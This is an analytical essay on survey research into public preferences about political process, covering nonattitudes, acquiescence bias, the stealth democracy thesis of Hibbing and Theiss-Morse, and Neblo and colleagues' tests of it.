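# How Firm Are Public Preferences About Political Process?

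## What a preference about political process is, and four ways it can be thin

A process preference is a view about how a political community should make its decisions and who should make them, whereas a policy preference is a view about what it should decide. Someone who wants lower taxes has a policy preference, but someone who wants voters to set the tax rate by referendum has a process preference, and may have no idea what the rate should be. The distinction matters most where people disagree for deep reasons, because they may be able to agree only on a procedure. For example, two neighbors who will never agree about abortion may both accept that parliament should settle it.

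Public support for referendums seems widespread. In 2012 the European Social Survey asked people how much it matters to a democracy that voters get the last word through referendums. In *If I'll win it, I want it*, Werner (2019) reports that 72.2% of respondents gave a score of eight or more out of ten. She adds that scholars and politicians often read such support as a reason to change political institutions. But the same score can come from someone who has thought about referendums for years, someone who first considered them during the interview, or someone who expects to win.

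Surveys also ask about procedures other than referendums. In a parliament, elected representatives decide. A panel of experts may decide instead, as central bankers do with interest rates. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary residents chosen by lottery hear evidence, debate it and make a recommendation or, more rarely, a decision. A person can sensibly want different procedures for different subjects. Werner describes a Spanish study by Wojcieszak in which support for letting citizens decide was highest for abortion, lower for migration and lowest for taxation. People who answer this way may just think that tax is complicated.

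### Four things that "thin" can mean

Critics who call the public's process preferences thin, shallow or soft may mean any of four things: the preference is absent or weak, it is inconsistent, it is unstable over time, or it depends on the result the person expects. An imagined respondent can show how different these faults are. Dennis drives a bus in a town that is debating whether to close its center to cars, and a pollster asks him whether a citizens' assembly should decide.

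Suppose the respondent has never heard of a citizens' assembly, but says yes to one because it sounds fair. He had no preference before the pollster asked, and survey researchers call his answer a nonattitude. (A weak preference is similar, except that he has heard of assemblies and likes them, but would drop the idea if it added anything to his local tax.) His answers may have no other fault. He may well say yes again next year, since an assembly will still sound fair, and he isn't supporting it for the outcome, since he has no idea what it would decide about cars.

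Suppose that he has read a good deal about assemblies and insists that this one should have the last word on the car ban, but also insists that the elected council should have it, because that is what he elects it to do. A year later he repeats both demands just as strongly, and he would make them whether he expected the ban to pass or to fail. His preferences are inconsistent, but they are strong and lasting, and they don't depend on the result.

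Or he wants the assembly in March but the council the following March, because in between he spent two evenings watching an assembly and decided that the loudest people ran it. He has good reasons both times, and his answers are coherent and don't depend on what happens to the car ban. His preference is unstable over time, but that may not be a fault, since people can change their minds because they have learned something.

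Dennis might also back the assembly because he thinks its members will reject the ban. If he learned that they were likely to approve it, he would want the council to decide. This is instrumental support, which a person gives to a procedure as a way to get a result. A person whose support is intrinsic backs the procedure whatever result it will produce. Instrumental support can be intense and consistent, and it can last for years. As long as opinion in the town doesn't change, Dennis will keep giving the same answer, and a pollster who asks only about this ban will mistake his support for intrinsic support.

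He could also say that he does not want to sit on an assembly or vote on the ban, and would like competent, honest people to handle it and leave him alone. This is a view about who should decide, even if it looks like apathy. He may hold it firmly for decades and on every subject, in which case it is not thin in any of the four senses. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, in *Stealth Democracy*, argue that many Americans want something close to this, and that many people combine "vague policy preferences and crystal-clear process preferences".

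### How researchers measure such views

Surveys most often measure preferences about political process by asking people whether they agree or disagree with statements such as "ordinary citizens should decide important issues directly". These statements are quick to write and answer, but they suffer from acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with statements regardless of their content.

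In *Survey Research*, a review of work on questionnaire design, Krosnick (1999) puts the average effect of people's tendency to agree with statements at about 10%. Some of the evidence comes from pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing". Across seven studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both statements, while 10% disagreed with both. If a fifth of respondents in a study of process preferences agree both that citizens should decide and that experts should decide, that is close to the rate found on subjects unrelated to politics. A tendency to agree cannot explain the 10% who disagreed with both statements.

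The reasons people acquiesce are less settled. Some may be agreeable by temperament, and some may defer to an interviewer of higher status. Krosnick favors a third explanation, that respondents save effort by settling for a passable answer. Most of the evidence he reviews fits this explanation, including findings that acquiescence is more common when questions are hard and when people are tired. One exception is that people who care little about a subject acquiesce no more than people who care a lot, so a contradictory pair of answers is poor evidence that the respondent was indifferent.

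Rating scales have a similar weakness. A respondent who wants to get through the interview can call every item on a list very important. Rankings make respondents choose between items, and Krosnick finds that they give more reliable data. The European Social Survey question was a rating, so someone who gave referendums eight out of ten could give parliament the same score.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by describing two or more procedures and asking which should decide. Respondents then know what the options are and cannot endorse all of them. Werner points out that earlier surveys often asked only whether people wanted "more referendums", a phrase that citizens understand in different and limited ways. She described one type of referendum to all her respondents, so she learned only about that type. Researchers who describe a procedure also teach respondents about it, so the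 answers show what people think just after hearing it explained, when they may have a more developed opinion than they did before.

None of these formats can detect instability if used only once. Two separate polls may both find 60% in favor of an assembly even though a large share of the town has changed sides, because equal numbers switched in each direction. A panel survey can reveal the switching because it questions the same people repeatedly, though it takes more than two rounds to distinguish a change of mind from a careless answer. Detecting instrumental support requires a different design, in which the researcher varies the proposal or the likely result and checks whether the same person's preferred procedure changes too.

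### Converse and the missing opinion

The idea that many survey answers have no opinion behind them goes back to a study that asked Americans the same policy questions in up to three interviews, about two years apart, in the late 1950s. Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, reported in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. He guessed that the figure for members of Congress would be about 18 in 20, but he had no panel data on them to check this.

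Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second interview should have been the better predictor. He concluded that the pattern fitted a public split into a "hard core" whose opinion never changes and a remainder who answer at random every time. In this "black and white" model, if a share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else flips a fair coin, the share who land on the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, which would mean that seven people in ten had no opinion.

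That sum is only an illustration, because the model fitted just one question almost perfectly. The question was whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, and Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds.

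Converse answered the objection that the questions were bad by showing that the same questions drew much steadier answers from people who cared enough about a subject to raise it unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Other scholars have still argued that most citizens have stable attitudes, which vague questions blur. This dispute bears directly on whether views about procedure last.

Converse asked about policy, including foreign aid, school desegregation and federal help for schools, so his findings apply to process preferences only by inference. Answers were less stable on subjects further from everyday life, and for most people a citizens' assembly is probably closer to foreign aid than to jobs in that respect. However, party loyalty was far steadier than any of the policy answers. Converse found this ironic, because a party is supposed to be a means to policy ends. But party loyalty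 is partly a view about who should govern, so people may be quite settled on that even when they are vague about policy.

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people for their opinion of the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third of respondents favored or opposed it. When the interviewer first explicitly offered them the chance to say they had no opinion, the share fell to about one in ten. The team later ran an experiment with three invented issues, giving different respondents different versions of the questions. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) concluded in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* that people answer largely because of pressure from the form of the question and the way "don't know" responses are handled.

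A third is a large share of people to give opinions on a made-up subject, though the other two thirds declined to. The figure measures willingness to answer, not the share of empty answers on real subjects, which at least some respondents know about. Offering a "no opinion" option does not fully solve the problem. Krosnick reports that it does not make the remaining answers more reliable, and that people who choose it often express meaningful views when pressed. Some are ambivalent, and some think they would need to know more before they were entitled to an opinion.

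### Answers made on the spot

Even the people who judged unknown laws guessed what the laws were about and then answered from beliefs they did hold. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them, and found that the answers correlated with respondents' confidence in the government.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, extended this kind of reasoning to ordinary questions. They started from the same instability that had troubled Converse. In 1980 an American panel answered questions about relations with Russia and about government services twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, when chance alone would have produced about 30%. Zaller and Feldman argued that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues, and that answers seldom shift because people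 have nothing in mind. When an interviewer asks, people average over whichever reasons come to mind. Which ones do is partly luck, though those they have thought about recently are more likely to.

If Dennis has ten reasons that bear on citizens' assemblies, six in favor and four against, and answers from whichever one occurs to him, he will say yes 60% of the time. His answers in two interviews will match with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, so on Converse's test he looks almost the same as someone with no opinion. If nine of his ten reasons were in favor, his answers would match 82% of the time.

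Zaller and Feldman looked for the conflicting reasons directly in a 1987 survey, in which interviewers asked people what had come to mind about jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. Roughly three quarters of respondents showed some sign of conflict when they had to stop and think before answering, compared with between 36% and 48% when they answered first and explained afterwards. In May, one teacher spoke emphatically for more government spending because of a crisis in the schools. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

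Recent thoughts can also shift the answers of a whole sample. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing if they had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question had made them think of equal treatment, and many then applied that rule to the second question. It is hard to say which figure was the real opinion.

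The evidence for the theory is indirect. Zaller and Feldman could test only the claim about conflicting reasons on its own, and their coders disagreed on how to classify 10% to 15% of people's remarks. Zaller later granted that the model in his 1992 book on public opinion explains attitudes that follow political elites but overlooks others that are harder to shape. Process preferences could be of either kind.

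Still, the theory changes what an unstable answer can mean. Converse would take Dennis's switch from yes to no as a sign that he has no preference, while Zaller and Feldman would suspect that he has reasons for both answers. One of those reasons may be the result he expects. If the car ban is in the news on the day the pollster calls, Dennis may answer a question about citizens' assemblies based on his view of the ban.

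## The stealth democracy thesis

Dennis can judge a citizens' assembly by its likely effect on the car ban only if he has a view about the ban. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, political scientists at the University of Nebraska, argue in *Stealth Democracy* that most people have no strong view on most subjects and would rather not need one. They say people want to stay out of politics without letting those who run it take advantage of them. The name comes from the stealth bomber, which is hard to detect on radar although everyone knows it exists. In a stealth democracy, citizens likewise know that democratic procedures exist but rarely notice them.

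In their 2002 book, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argued that many politicians and social scientists had it backward when they believed that Americans distrusted elites and wanted more power for themselves.

### From indifference to neutral decision makers

The argument starts from the claim that people care about one or two issues at most, which Hibbing and Theiss-Morse make in *The Benefits of Studying the Processes People Want*, the opening of the book's first part. If so, getting the policies they want should do little to make people more satisfied with government. In the chapter *Policy Space and American Politics* (2002), they review earlier research on whether policy drives satisfaction, add some evidence of their own, and answer "partially yes, but mainly no". Catherine Rudder, a political scientist at George Mason University, objected at a Wilson Center discussion of the book that caring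 about one or two issues can be enough to matter, because a few voters at the margin often decide elections. Both claims could be right, since someone who votes on gun law alone may help decide a close race and still be indifferent to nearly everything the winner does in office.

People also believe that Americans broadly agree with each other. *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse 2002) reports that 80% of respondents in a 1998 survey by the two authors thought there was wide agreement on the country's most important problem. Their own answers varied so much that the most common one, crime, came from only 6.5% of them. Psychologists call this false consensus, the tendency to take one's own attitudes as typical. Theiss-Morse thinks it applies to interest as well as opinion, so a person bored by farm subsidies will assume that nearly everyone else is too.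 The 6.5% figure probably depends on how finely the researchers sorted the answers (drugs and crime could be one problem or two), but wide agreement seems unlikely under any sorting.

Theiss-Morse suggests that people who think everyone wants the same things blame special interests when politicians argue for months. They reason that ordinary people don't care enough to cause such a fight, so someone with something to gain must be behind it. One focus group member complained that politicians on two sides were always fighting, although both were "supposed to be working for this common good". To people who reason this way, debate and compromise look like signs of corruption, even though they are how people who disagree usually reach a decision.

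If people agree on the goals, governing also starts to look like management. The remaining job is to reach those goals efficiently, which calls for competent people with nothing to gain. Citizens don't need to instruct or watch such people, though they do want a way to be heard. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse call this arrangement "unobtrusive accountability". Theiss-Morse describes officials who know ordinary life so well that they need no instructions, but who would take a citizen's request extremely seriously if one ever came. This leaves open whether a power that hardly anyone uses can make a government legitimate.

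The evidence for these steps is uneven. Theiss-Morse reports both the belief in consensus and the dislike of debate, but not whether the same people held both. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse say that many people can't stand political conflict, while many others think it unnecessary. Only the second group needs to believe in a consensus.

### Why the same people can look like populists

Taken at face value, the 1998 survey suggests that the public wanted more power. In *Public Assessments of People and Politicians* (2002), Hibbing and Theiss-Morse report that 78% of respondents thought the American people had too little power, while only 5% said the same of the federal government. *Americans' Desire for Stealth Democracy* (2002) adds that two thirds wanted ordinary citizens to have more input at the expense of elected officials. Yet many people doubted that their fellow citizens were informed, competent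 or trustworthy, and it is not obvious why they would want to give more power to people they considered incompetent. Many also had little desire to get involved themselves.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse answer that people would do it to stop someone worse. They compare citizens to children who care less about getting a privilege than about keeping it from their siblings. Peter Levine, who writes about civic engagement, spells out the ranking this implies in *who wants to deliberate?*. His post discusses a study in which Neblo and colleagues challenge the thesis. Government by trustworthy elites with nothing to gain comes first. Direct democracy, such as referendums, comes second, because it keeps the actual, corrupt elites in check. Participatory democracy comes last, because it requires a lot of talk and work from citizens. Dennis, for instance, would most like honest officials to settle the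 car ban. If he suspects that the councilors own the parking garages, he would rather have a referendum, which would take him ten minutes. He would least like to spend his evenings at meetings about it.

This ranking leaves out the government that people think they have, which is run by selfish elites with nobody to check them. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse write that Americans dislike sustained involvement, but dislike even more a system in which decision makers profit at everyone else's expense. That system therefore belongs in fourth place, below participation. Dennis would go to the meetings if the only alternative were to let the garage owners decide on the ban. A poll that offers a choice between elected officials and the people leaves out neutral officials, the favorite option, so a respondent who would prefer them may ask for more power for the people instead.

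Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's own first measure had this defect. Political scientists often place people on a policy scale, such as one from massive cuts in defense spending to massive increases. In *Process Space* (2002), Hibbing and Theiss-Morse keep the scale but look for something people care about more than policy. Their "process space" runs from decisions made only by the people to decisions made only by elected officials. As they report in *Attitudes toward Specific Processes* (2002), respondents put themselves right in the middle.

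A middle position on the scale may mean that someone wants the people and the politicians to share power, or that they have no view and picked a safe answer. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse offer a third reading, in which people dislike both ends of the scale because one leaves decisions to selfish elites and the other makes citizens do the work. They admit that the scale gives the "inaccurate impression that people do want to be more involved", and ask readers to imagine two scales instead, one for the influence of selfish elites and one for the effort asked of citizens. All three readings are consistent with the answers.

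An experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse gives some separate support for ranking participation low. Participants who could tell a self-interested decision maker what they wanted were much more upset by the outcome and the process than those who had no say. Theiss-Morse's explanation is that a decision maker who has heard your plea and still decides in her own favor can't claim ignorance. However, Tom Tyler, a social psychologist, and his colleagues found that people in an Illinois traffic and misdemeanor court accepted even adverse decisions more readily if they felt they had been able to put their case. Theiss-Morse replies that people see judges as neutral but don't see members of Congress that way. The experiment is therefore a reason to be careful about consulting people on behalf of officials they distrust. It isn't evidence against participation when the people deciding are neutral,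 and Tyler's finding supports participation in that case.

### What the 1998 survey asked

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse held eight focus groups in 1997, from New England to California, and Gallup conducted their national survey the following spring. The focus groups produced the most vivid evidence that people avoid politics. A woman named Carol had gone to a city council meeting for a class, but once she no longer had to go, she stayed at home, where it was warm and *Wheel of Fortune* was on. She clearly doesn't want to take part, but we learn little from her account about who she thinks should decide.

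The survey came closer to that with four statements, now known as the stealth items. Theiss-Morse reports that 86% of respondents agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they would "stop talking and just ...". (A summary of the authors' talk at the Wilson Center puts this at 80%.) Sixty percent agreed that "what people call compromise is really just selling out on one's ...". Nearly a third thought government would run better if successful business people made the decisions, and a similar share said the same of "non-elected, independent experts rather than politicians or the people". In all, 47% agreed with at least one of these last two ideas.

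Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's best-known figures are that 93.5% of respondents agreed with at least one of three stealth statements and 76% with at least two. The first figure is weak evidence of near-unanimous support for stealth democracy, because it could not have been lower than 86%, the share who agreed with the statement about talking. The three statements are probably those on talking and compromise, plus agreement with either business people or experts. If so, and if respondents' answers to the three were unrelated, 1 − (0.14 × 0.40 × 0.53), or 97%, would agree with at least one and about 72% with at least two. The actual figures are close to that, so people who wanted officials to stop talking were apparently not much more likely than anyone else to reject compromise or to want experts in charge. This is some evidence against the thesis that all these answers come from one picture of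 government, although badly worded statements could also have hidden a connection.

Given the wording, people could agree with these statements for other reasons. Few people would object to action on important problems, whatever they think of debate. A fierce partisan might agree that compromise means selling out because he wants his own side to fight harder, which is nearly the opposite of wanting neutral managers. Agreement also counts as the stealth answer on all four statements, so acquiescence bias may have inflated the scores.

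The items on rule by disinterested elites drew less support than one might expect if this were people's first choice. Just over half of respondents agreed with neither the item about business people nor the one about experts. Theiss-Morse defends the items as an attempt to measure something difficult, since people who think politicians are irreparably selfish will struggle to imagine elites who aren't. Successful business people also seem a poor example of decision makers with nothing to gain.

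### Approval after September 2001

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse finished the book soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and saw support for their thesis in what followed. Nine in ten Americans approved of President Bush's performance, three in four approved of Congress, and trust in government rose to its highest level in forty years. Meanwhile, power moved from Congress, the states and the public toward the president, the military and appointed officials. Partisan disputes were barely visible, and special interests were quiet. If people approve of government only when it becomes more accountable to them, approval should not have risen.

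The authors concede that approval of Congress rose in the autumn of 2001 mainly because of patriotism and the rally effect, in which a public under threat gathers behind its leaders. A rally effect would have raised approval even if Congress had gone on arguing as usual, so it is hard to say how much of the rise process explains. Politicians stopped quarreling in public during the crisis, and researchers could separate the two causes only with a crisis in which the quarreling continued or a period in which it stopped without a crisis.

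Policy could also explain the rise in approval. By the authors' own account, Americans widely shared the aims of striking back at Osama bin Laden and making the country secure, and the government was pursuing both. People who judge a government only by its policies would also have been pleased. The episode is therefore weak evidence that people prefer less accountability, though it is a good counterexample to the claim that approval always depends on accountability.

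### Clear about motives and vague about institutions

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse call the public's policy preferences vague, but readers can easily misread their stealth democracy thesis as saying that the public has no view about process. A person who never wants to see the political process can still insist that nobody profits from it, just as a patient who wants to be unconscious during an operation may care a great deal whether the surgeon earns a commission on it. In *The Processes People Want* (2002), Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe the public as "hypersensitive" to the possibility that someone is profiting. If they are right, a wish for invisible government is not a nonattitude, and low attendance at public meetings doesn't show that people lack process preferences.

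*Using Process Space to Explain Features of American Politics* (2002) also argues that these preferences have consequences. People who think government works differently from how they want it to may disapprove of it, support reforms, vote for candidates who promise reform, and be less willing to obey the law. The paper presents evidence that process views matter for all four, which would be surprising if people's survey answers about process were empty. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the process views came first. Someone who is angry about his taxes may go on to criticize the procedures that produced them.

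However, several of Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's findings support the charge that these preferences are thin. People know very little about how institutions work. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse don't expect people to have opinions on how many senators it should take to end a debate, and see no reason why they should have them. The larger gap is in people's views on which institution could supply decision makers with nothing to gain. "Honest people should decide" is a clear preference, but Dennis's town couldn't use it to choose between the council, a panel of traffic engineers and a citizens' assembly. Many people may have no preference at all about how a specific procedure should be designed.

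Some of the answers also look inconsistent. If 78% of respondents said that the people had too little power and 47% wanted decisions left to business people or experts, at least 25% must have said both. The ranking can reconcile those answers, since it puts neutral elites first and treats power for the people as the fallback. But someone who agreed with both ideas without noticing the conflict would have given the same answers. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse inferred the ranking, and they acknowledge that this involved "interpretational liberties" with "admittedly circumstantial data".

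The claim that people want to keep the option of holding leaders accountable rests on similar evidence. Muhlberger (2018), in *Stealth Democracy: Authoritarianism and Democratic Deliberation*, points out that none of the national survey questions established whether people who agreed with the stealth items wanted to keep any oversight of their leaders. He also criticizes the interpretation of the focus groups for lacking a rigorous analysis of what participants said. The question of oversight matters because citizens who want to hand over power but be able to take it back still want a form of democracy, while those who only want to hand it over may not. *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) examines this doubt, including whether such citizens would accept leaders who bend the rules.

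People's willingness to hold accountability in reserve may also depend on results. A bus rider might be content with invisible government for years because it has never changed his route. When it does, he may suddenly want a public vote. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would say that the reserve power exists for such cases. But most people have little at stake when they answer a survey about government in general, so their answers can't show whether they would still favor quiet, expert rule on the one or two issues they care about.

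Theiss-Morse gives another reason to doubt that the preference is settled. She thinks people's willingness to accept stealth democracy is based on, or at least encouraged by, misunderstandings of politics. Her remedy is civic education that shows students how much Americans legitimately disagree and uses simulations to show how hard it is to reach agreement. If this worked, people who dislike debate because they think it unnecessary should come to tolerate it. People who simply hate conflict might not change at all, and agreement with the stealth items doesn't distinguish the two groups. Her remedy is also in some tension with the book's introduction, where she and Hibbing call the aversion to politics a "basic and sensible trait".

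### How the authors revised their account

Almost twenty years later, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse returned to the subject with Matthew Hibbing and David Fortunato in *Who Do the People Want to Govern?* (2021). They judge that measurement had relied largely on four survey items "that are not up to the task". They still hold that people want elites to make the important decisions, but now only after those elites have gained a deep appreciation of the problems that ordinary people face. The earlier theory already included officials who understood ordinary life, but it focused mainly on selfishness. In the revised theory, people expect more of decision makers, because an official can be honest without understanding those problems.

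More than 50 new items were developed to replace the old ones. Pilet, Vittori and colleagues (2023) explain in *Who do Europeans want to govern?* that the final set of 21 was chosen using a survey of 800 Americans. A factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, sorted the 21 items into seven dimensions. Two concern the abilities of citizens and of politicians. Four concern who should have more power: the people, scientific experts, a group made up of religious, military and business leaders, or newcomers close to ordinary life. The last concerns how politicians should govern, and includes statements that government would run better if elected officials deliberated or compromised more. Agreeing with these statements, unlike agreeing with the 1998 items, indicates support for debate.

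The new dimensions cast doubt on adding together support for business people and for experts. Americans who wanted more power for business, military and religious leaders tended to be conservative, while those who wanted more for scientists tended to be liberal. The 47% in the 1998 survey may therefore have combined two groups with quite different ideas of who can be trusted. In support of the original thesis, Americans who knew more about politics had less faith in citizens' abilities and were more opposed to giving them power, so ignorance alone can't explain a preference for leaving decisions to others.

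In January 2022, Pilet and colleagues asked at least 1,500 people in each of nine European countries about the 21 statements. They found five dimensions instead of seven. Europeans who thought badly of politicians were also more likely to want referendums, as one would expect if direct democracy is mainly a check on bad elites. In the United States, where Hibbing and Theiss-Morse first made that argument, statements about power for the people formed a separate dimension.

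Two of the statements come especially close to the stealth democracy thesis. One would give more power to politicians who can't benefit personally, and the other to people who have experienced real-world problems. In the pooled European data, neither was strongly tied to any of the five dimensions. The highest loading for each, which measures how closely a statement is tied to a dimension, was 0.31, below the cut-off of 0.4 that Pilet and colleagues used. Europeans may still have accepted both ideas, because even a statement that nearly everyone accepts can be weakly tied to the others.

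## Tests of whether people want politics kept out of sight

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that people take part in politics only to stop selfish officials. If so, people should want to take part less when officials are honest. Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) tested that prediction in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*. They accept that many Americans hold stealth beliefs, and that many would settle for stealth democracy if they had little else to choose from. But they dispute that people would still want it if something better were on offer.

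### Would honest politics keep people at home?

A preference is conditional when it depends on the answer to another question. Suppose Dennis is deciding whether to go to a public meeting about the car ban, and doesn't yet know whether the councilors own the parking garages. According to the stealth democracy thesis, he will go if he learns that they do, to stop them from enriching themselves, and stay at home if he learns that they don't. Deliberative democrats, who think political decisions should come out of public discussion, expect him to go if he learns that they don't own the garages, because honest councilors might listen to him, and to stay at home if he learns that they do, because he would be wasting his evening. Someone who knows only that Dennis stayed at home can't tell which account is right.

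In September 2008, Neblo and colleagues asked 404 members of an online survey panel whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved in politics if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence on it. They then asked the same question about those groups having more influence. Only 8% followed the stealth pattern, losing interest as politics became cleaner and gaining it as politics became more corrupt. Another 62% followed the opposite, deliberative pattern, and 30% gave the same answer both times. When the questions were about sessions with a member of Congress, people who fit the deliberative pattern outnumbered those who fit the stealth pattern by more than eleven to one.

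The 62% is probably too high. Respondents saw both questions on one screen, and Neblo and colleagues did not randomize the order. People who have just said that cleaner politics would interest them more may feel that they ought to give the opposite answer to the next question. "More interested" is also the more flattering answer to the first question, so this pressure would push people toward the deliberative pattern. Respondents also could not answer that corruption would make no difference, because the only options were definitely or probably more interested and definitely or probably less interested.

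Still, these faults would have to be very large for the stealth democracy thesis to hold. For the two patterns to be equally common, 27% of the sample would have to switch from the deliberative pattern to the stealth one, which is more than two in five of the people who gave the deliberative answers. Screen layout seems unlikely to change that many people's answers.

More seriously, the questions measure whether someone's interest would rise or fall, but not how interested they would be. Someone who never thinks about politics, but would think about it slightly more if it were honest, counts toward the 62%. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse could therefore be right that most people want little involvement, even though they seem wrong about what would happen if politics became cleaner.

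### Agreeing that officials should debate and that they should stop talking

Acquiescence bias may have inflated the 1998 scores, so Neblo and colleagues wrote a counterpart to each stealth item, called a sunshine item, for which agreement would indicate the opposite view. They put all eight statements to respondents in a large 2006 election survey, which, unlike the 1998 survey, let people say that they neither agreed nor disagreed.

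The counterpart to the statement that officials should stop talking is that they should "discuss and debate things thoroughly" before making major policy changes. The counterpart to leaving decisions to unelected experts is that the people and their representatives should have the final say. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement in these pairs and in the two pairs on compromise and business people. The last column gives the minimum share who must have agreed with both statements in a pair. If 66% agreed with one statement and 92% with the other, at least 58% must have agreed with both.

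| Subject | Agreed with stealth item | Agreed with sunshine item | Lowest possible share agreeing with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 66% | 92% | 58% |
| Compromise | 43% | 83% | 26% |
| Business people | 18% | 73% | 0% |
| Experts | 13% | 80% | 0% |

Agreement with the stealth items was much lower than in 1998, when nearly a third had wanted experts to decide. Most of the difference seems to come from the new middle option, because when Neblo and colleagues leave out the people who chose it, agreement is close to the 1998 level. Many of the people who backed rule by experts in 1998 may therefore have had a weak preference or none, and would have said so if the survey had offered a middle option.

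How strongly people agreed with the stealth items barely predicted how they answered the sunshine items. The correlation between the two scores was −0.07, which means they share about half of one percent of their variation (the correlation squared). If the sunshine items were the reverse of the stealth items, people who scored high on one set would score low on the other, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

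Acquiescence bias could produce this result. People who agree with everything score high on both sets, and enough of them would hide a negative correlation among everyone else. Neblo and colleagues therefore estimated the general tendency to agree as a separate factor and removed its effect, but the correlation only moved to −0.12. They also found that just 4% of people agreed with all eight statements. Acquiescence may well have raised the scores a little, but it can't be the main reason the two sets are unrelated.

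A likelier statistical explanation is that nearly everyone agreed with the sunshine items. A scale is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything if most people are bunched at one end. Neblo and colleagues say that the scale runs from "tepid to strong support" for textbook democracy, and that it can't identify many people who reject debate and elected control because there are so few of them.

The statements form only four pairs, so anyone who agreed with five or more must have agreed with both statements in at least one pair. Neblo and colleagues report in their appendix that 67% of respondents agreed with five or more, and 36% with six or more, which requires agreeing with both statements in at least two pairs. On other subjects, Krosnick found that an average of 22% agreed with both of two contradictory statements. Respondents here had four chances to contradict themselves, but at least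 58% did so on the debate pair alone.

### Inconsistency, or an ideal and a fallback?

Neblo and colleagues think these people's sunshine answers describe how they believe representative democracy should work, while their stealth answers describe what they would accept as an improvement on a corrupt status quo. They therefore don't think these people are confused. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse put government by disinterested elites at the top of the public's ranking, but Neblo and colleagues put elected representatives who debate and consult citizens above it. Dennis would most like the council to debate the car ban properly and ask him what he thinks, but if it won't do that, he would like honest officials to decide.

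Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded from their focus groups that most people reject the idea that officials debate because they represent different constituencies. But when Neblo and colleagues turned that idea into a survey statement, 84% agreed and 6% disagreed. Agreeing was the easy answer here too, but acquiescence can't explain why so few people objected to an idea that most people supposedly reject.

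They also interviewed a small convenience sample about the items on business people and experts. Many who agreed that business people should make the decisions meant that someone like Michael Bloomberg would make a good candidate for office. The idea of oil executives writing energy policy was unpopular, even among people who had agreed with the statement. People who seem to reject democracy in their answers may therefore be thinking about whom to vote for.

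However, Neblo and colleagues reached their interpretation after seeing the results. They wrote the sunshine items to improve the stealth scale, and looked for an explanation when the items formed a separate scale instead. They say so in the appendix, where they also grant that the paired statements are not quite opposites. Someone who thinks Congress talks a great deal but rarely debates anything can consistently agree with both statements about debate.

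The idea of a fallback also fits some items better than others. People might settle for rule by experts if politicians were hopeless, but it is odd to speak of settling for the view that compromise betrays principle, since that is a claim about what compromise is. Yet the overlap is guaranteed only on debate and compromise, and there may be hardly any on experts and business people. The contrast between an ideal and current practice explains the overlap better than a second choice does, because someone can value compromise in general and despise the compromises he reads about.

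The other explanation is that the answers are inconsistent. Neblo and colleagues reject the idea that they are nonattitudes, because random answers would predict nothing, and these predicted, among other things, who accepted an invitation to meet a member of Congress. That is a good argument against randomness, but the answers could still depend on what each question brings to mind, as Zaller and Feldman describe. A statement about politicians who won't stop talking makes people think of bickering, and one about major policy changes makes them think of rushed laws. A respondent can have real reasons for both answers without having worked out when debate is worth the time.

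Researchers could test whether people hold a conditional view by showing them their two answers and asking them to explain. Someone with such a view should be able to say when debate should stop. Until that is tested, the sunshine items are strong evidence against the claim that most people object to debate itself, but much weaker evidence that they have a considered view of how much debate they want.

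### An invitation from a member of Congress

Telling a pollster that debate is important takes little effort. In the 2006 election survey, Neblo and colleagues also described a session in which citizens would discuss politics and asked people how interested they would be in taking part. Only 17% said they were "not too" or "not at all" interested, while 29% were somewhat interested and 54% were extremely or quite interested.

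Neblo and colleagues randomly varied how they described the session. People were more interested if they would meet their member of Congress, and if they would get $25. Whether the session lasted an hour or a whole day made no detectable difference. Neblo and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have been unable to picture the practical demands of attending. Because $25 affected people's interest but the loss of a day did not, they were probably not thinking very hard about their schedules, and much of their stated interest may be weak.

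That summer and early fall, Neblo and colleagues invited a random sample of people in 13 congressional districts to real sessions, most of which were online discussions of immigration with their own member of Congress. Of those invited, 65% agreed in principle. The researchers then assigned some of the willing people to a session and the rest to control groups. Of those assigned to a session, 34% turned up.

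Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 22% of everyone asked would have attended if all the willing people had been given a place. That is a lot for an event that required four surveys, some background reading and a free hour at a fixed time, though the people asked already belonged to a survey panel. Two thirds of those who said yes and got a place did not come. Neblo and colleagues attribute this mostly to schedule clashes, because they found little else that separated the people who came from those who didn't. The people who came also differed from those who had refused in mostly the same ways as the willing differed from the unwilling, which suggests that people who said yes were not just being polite.

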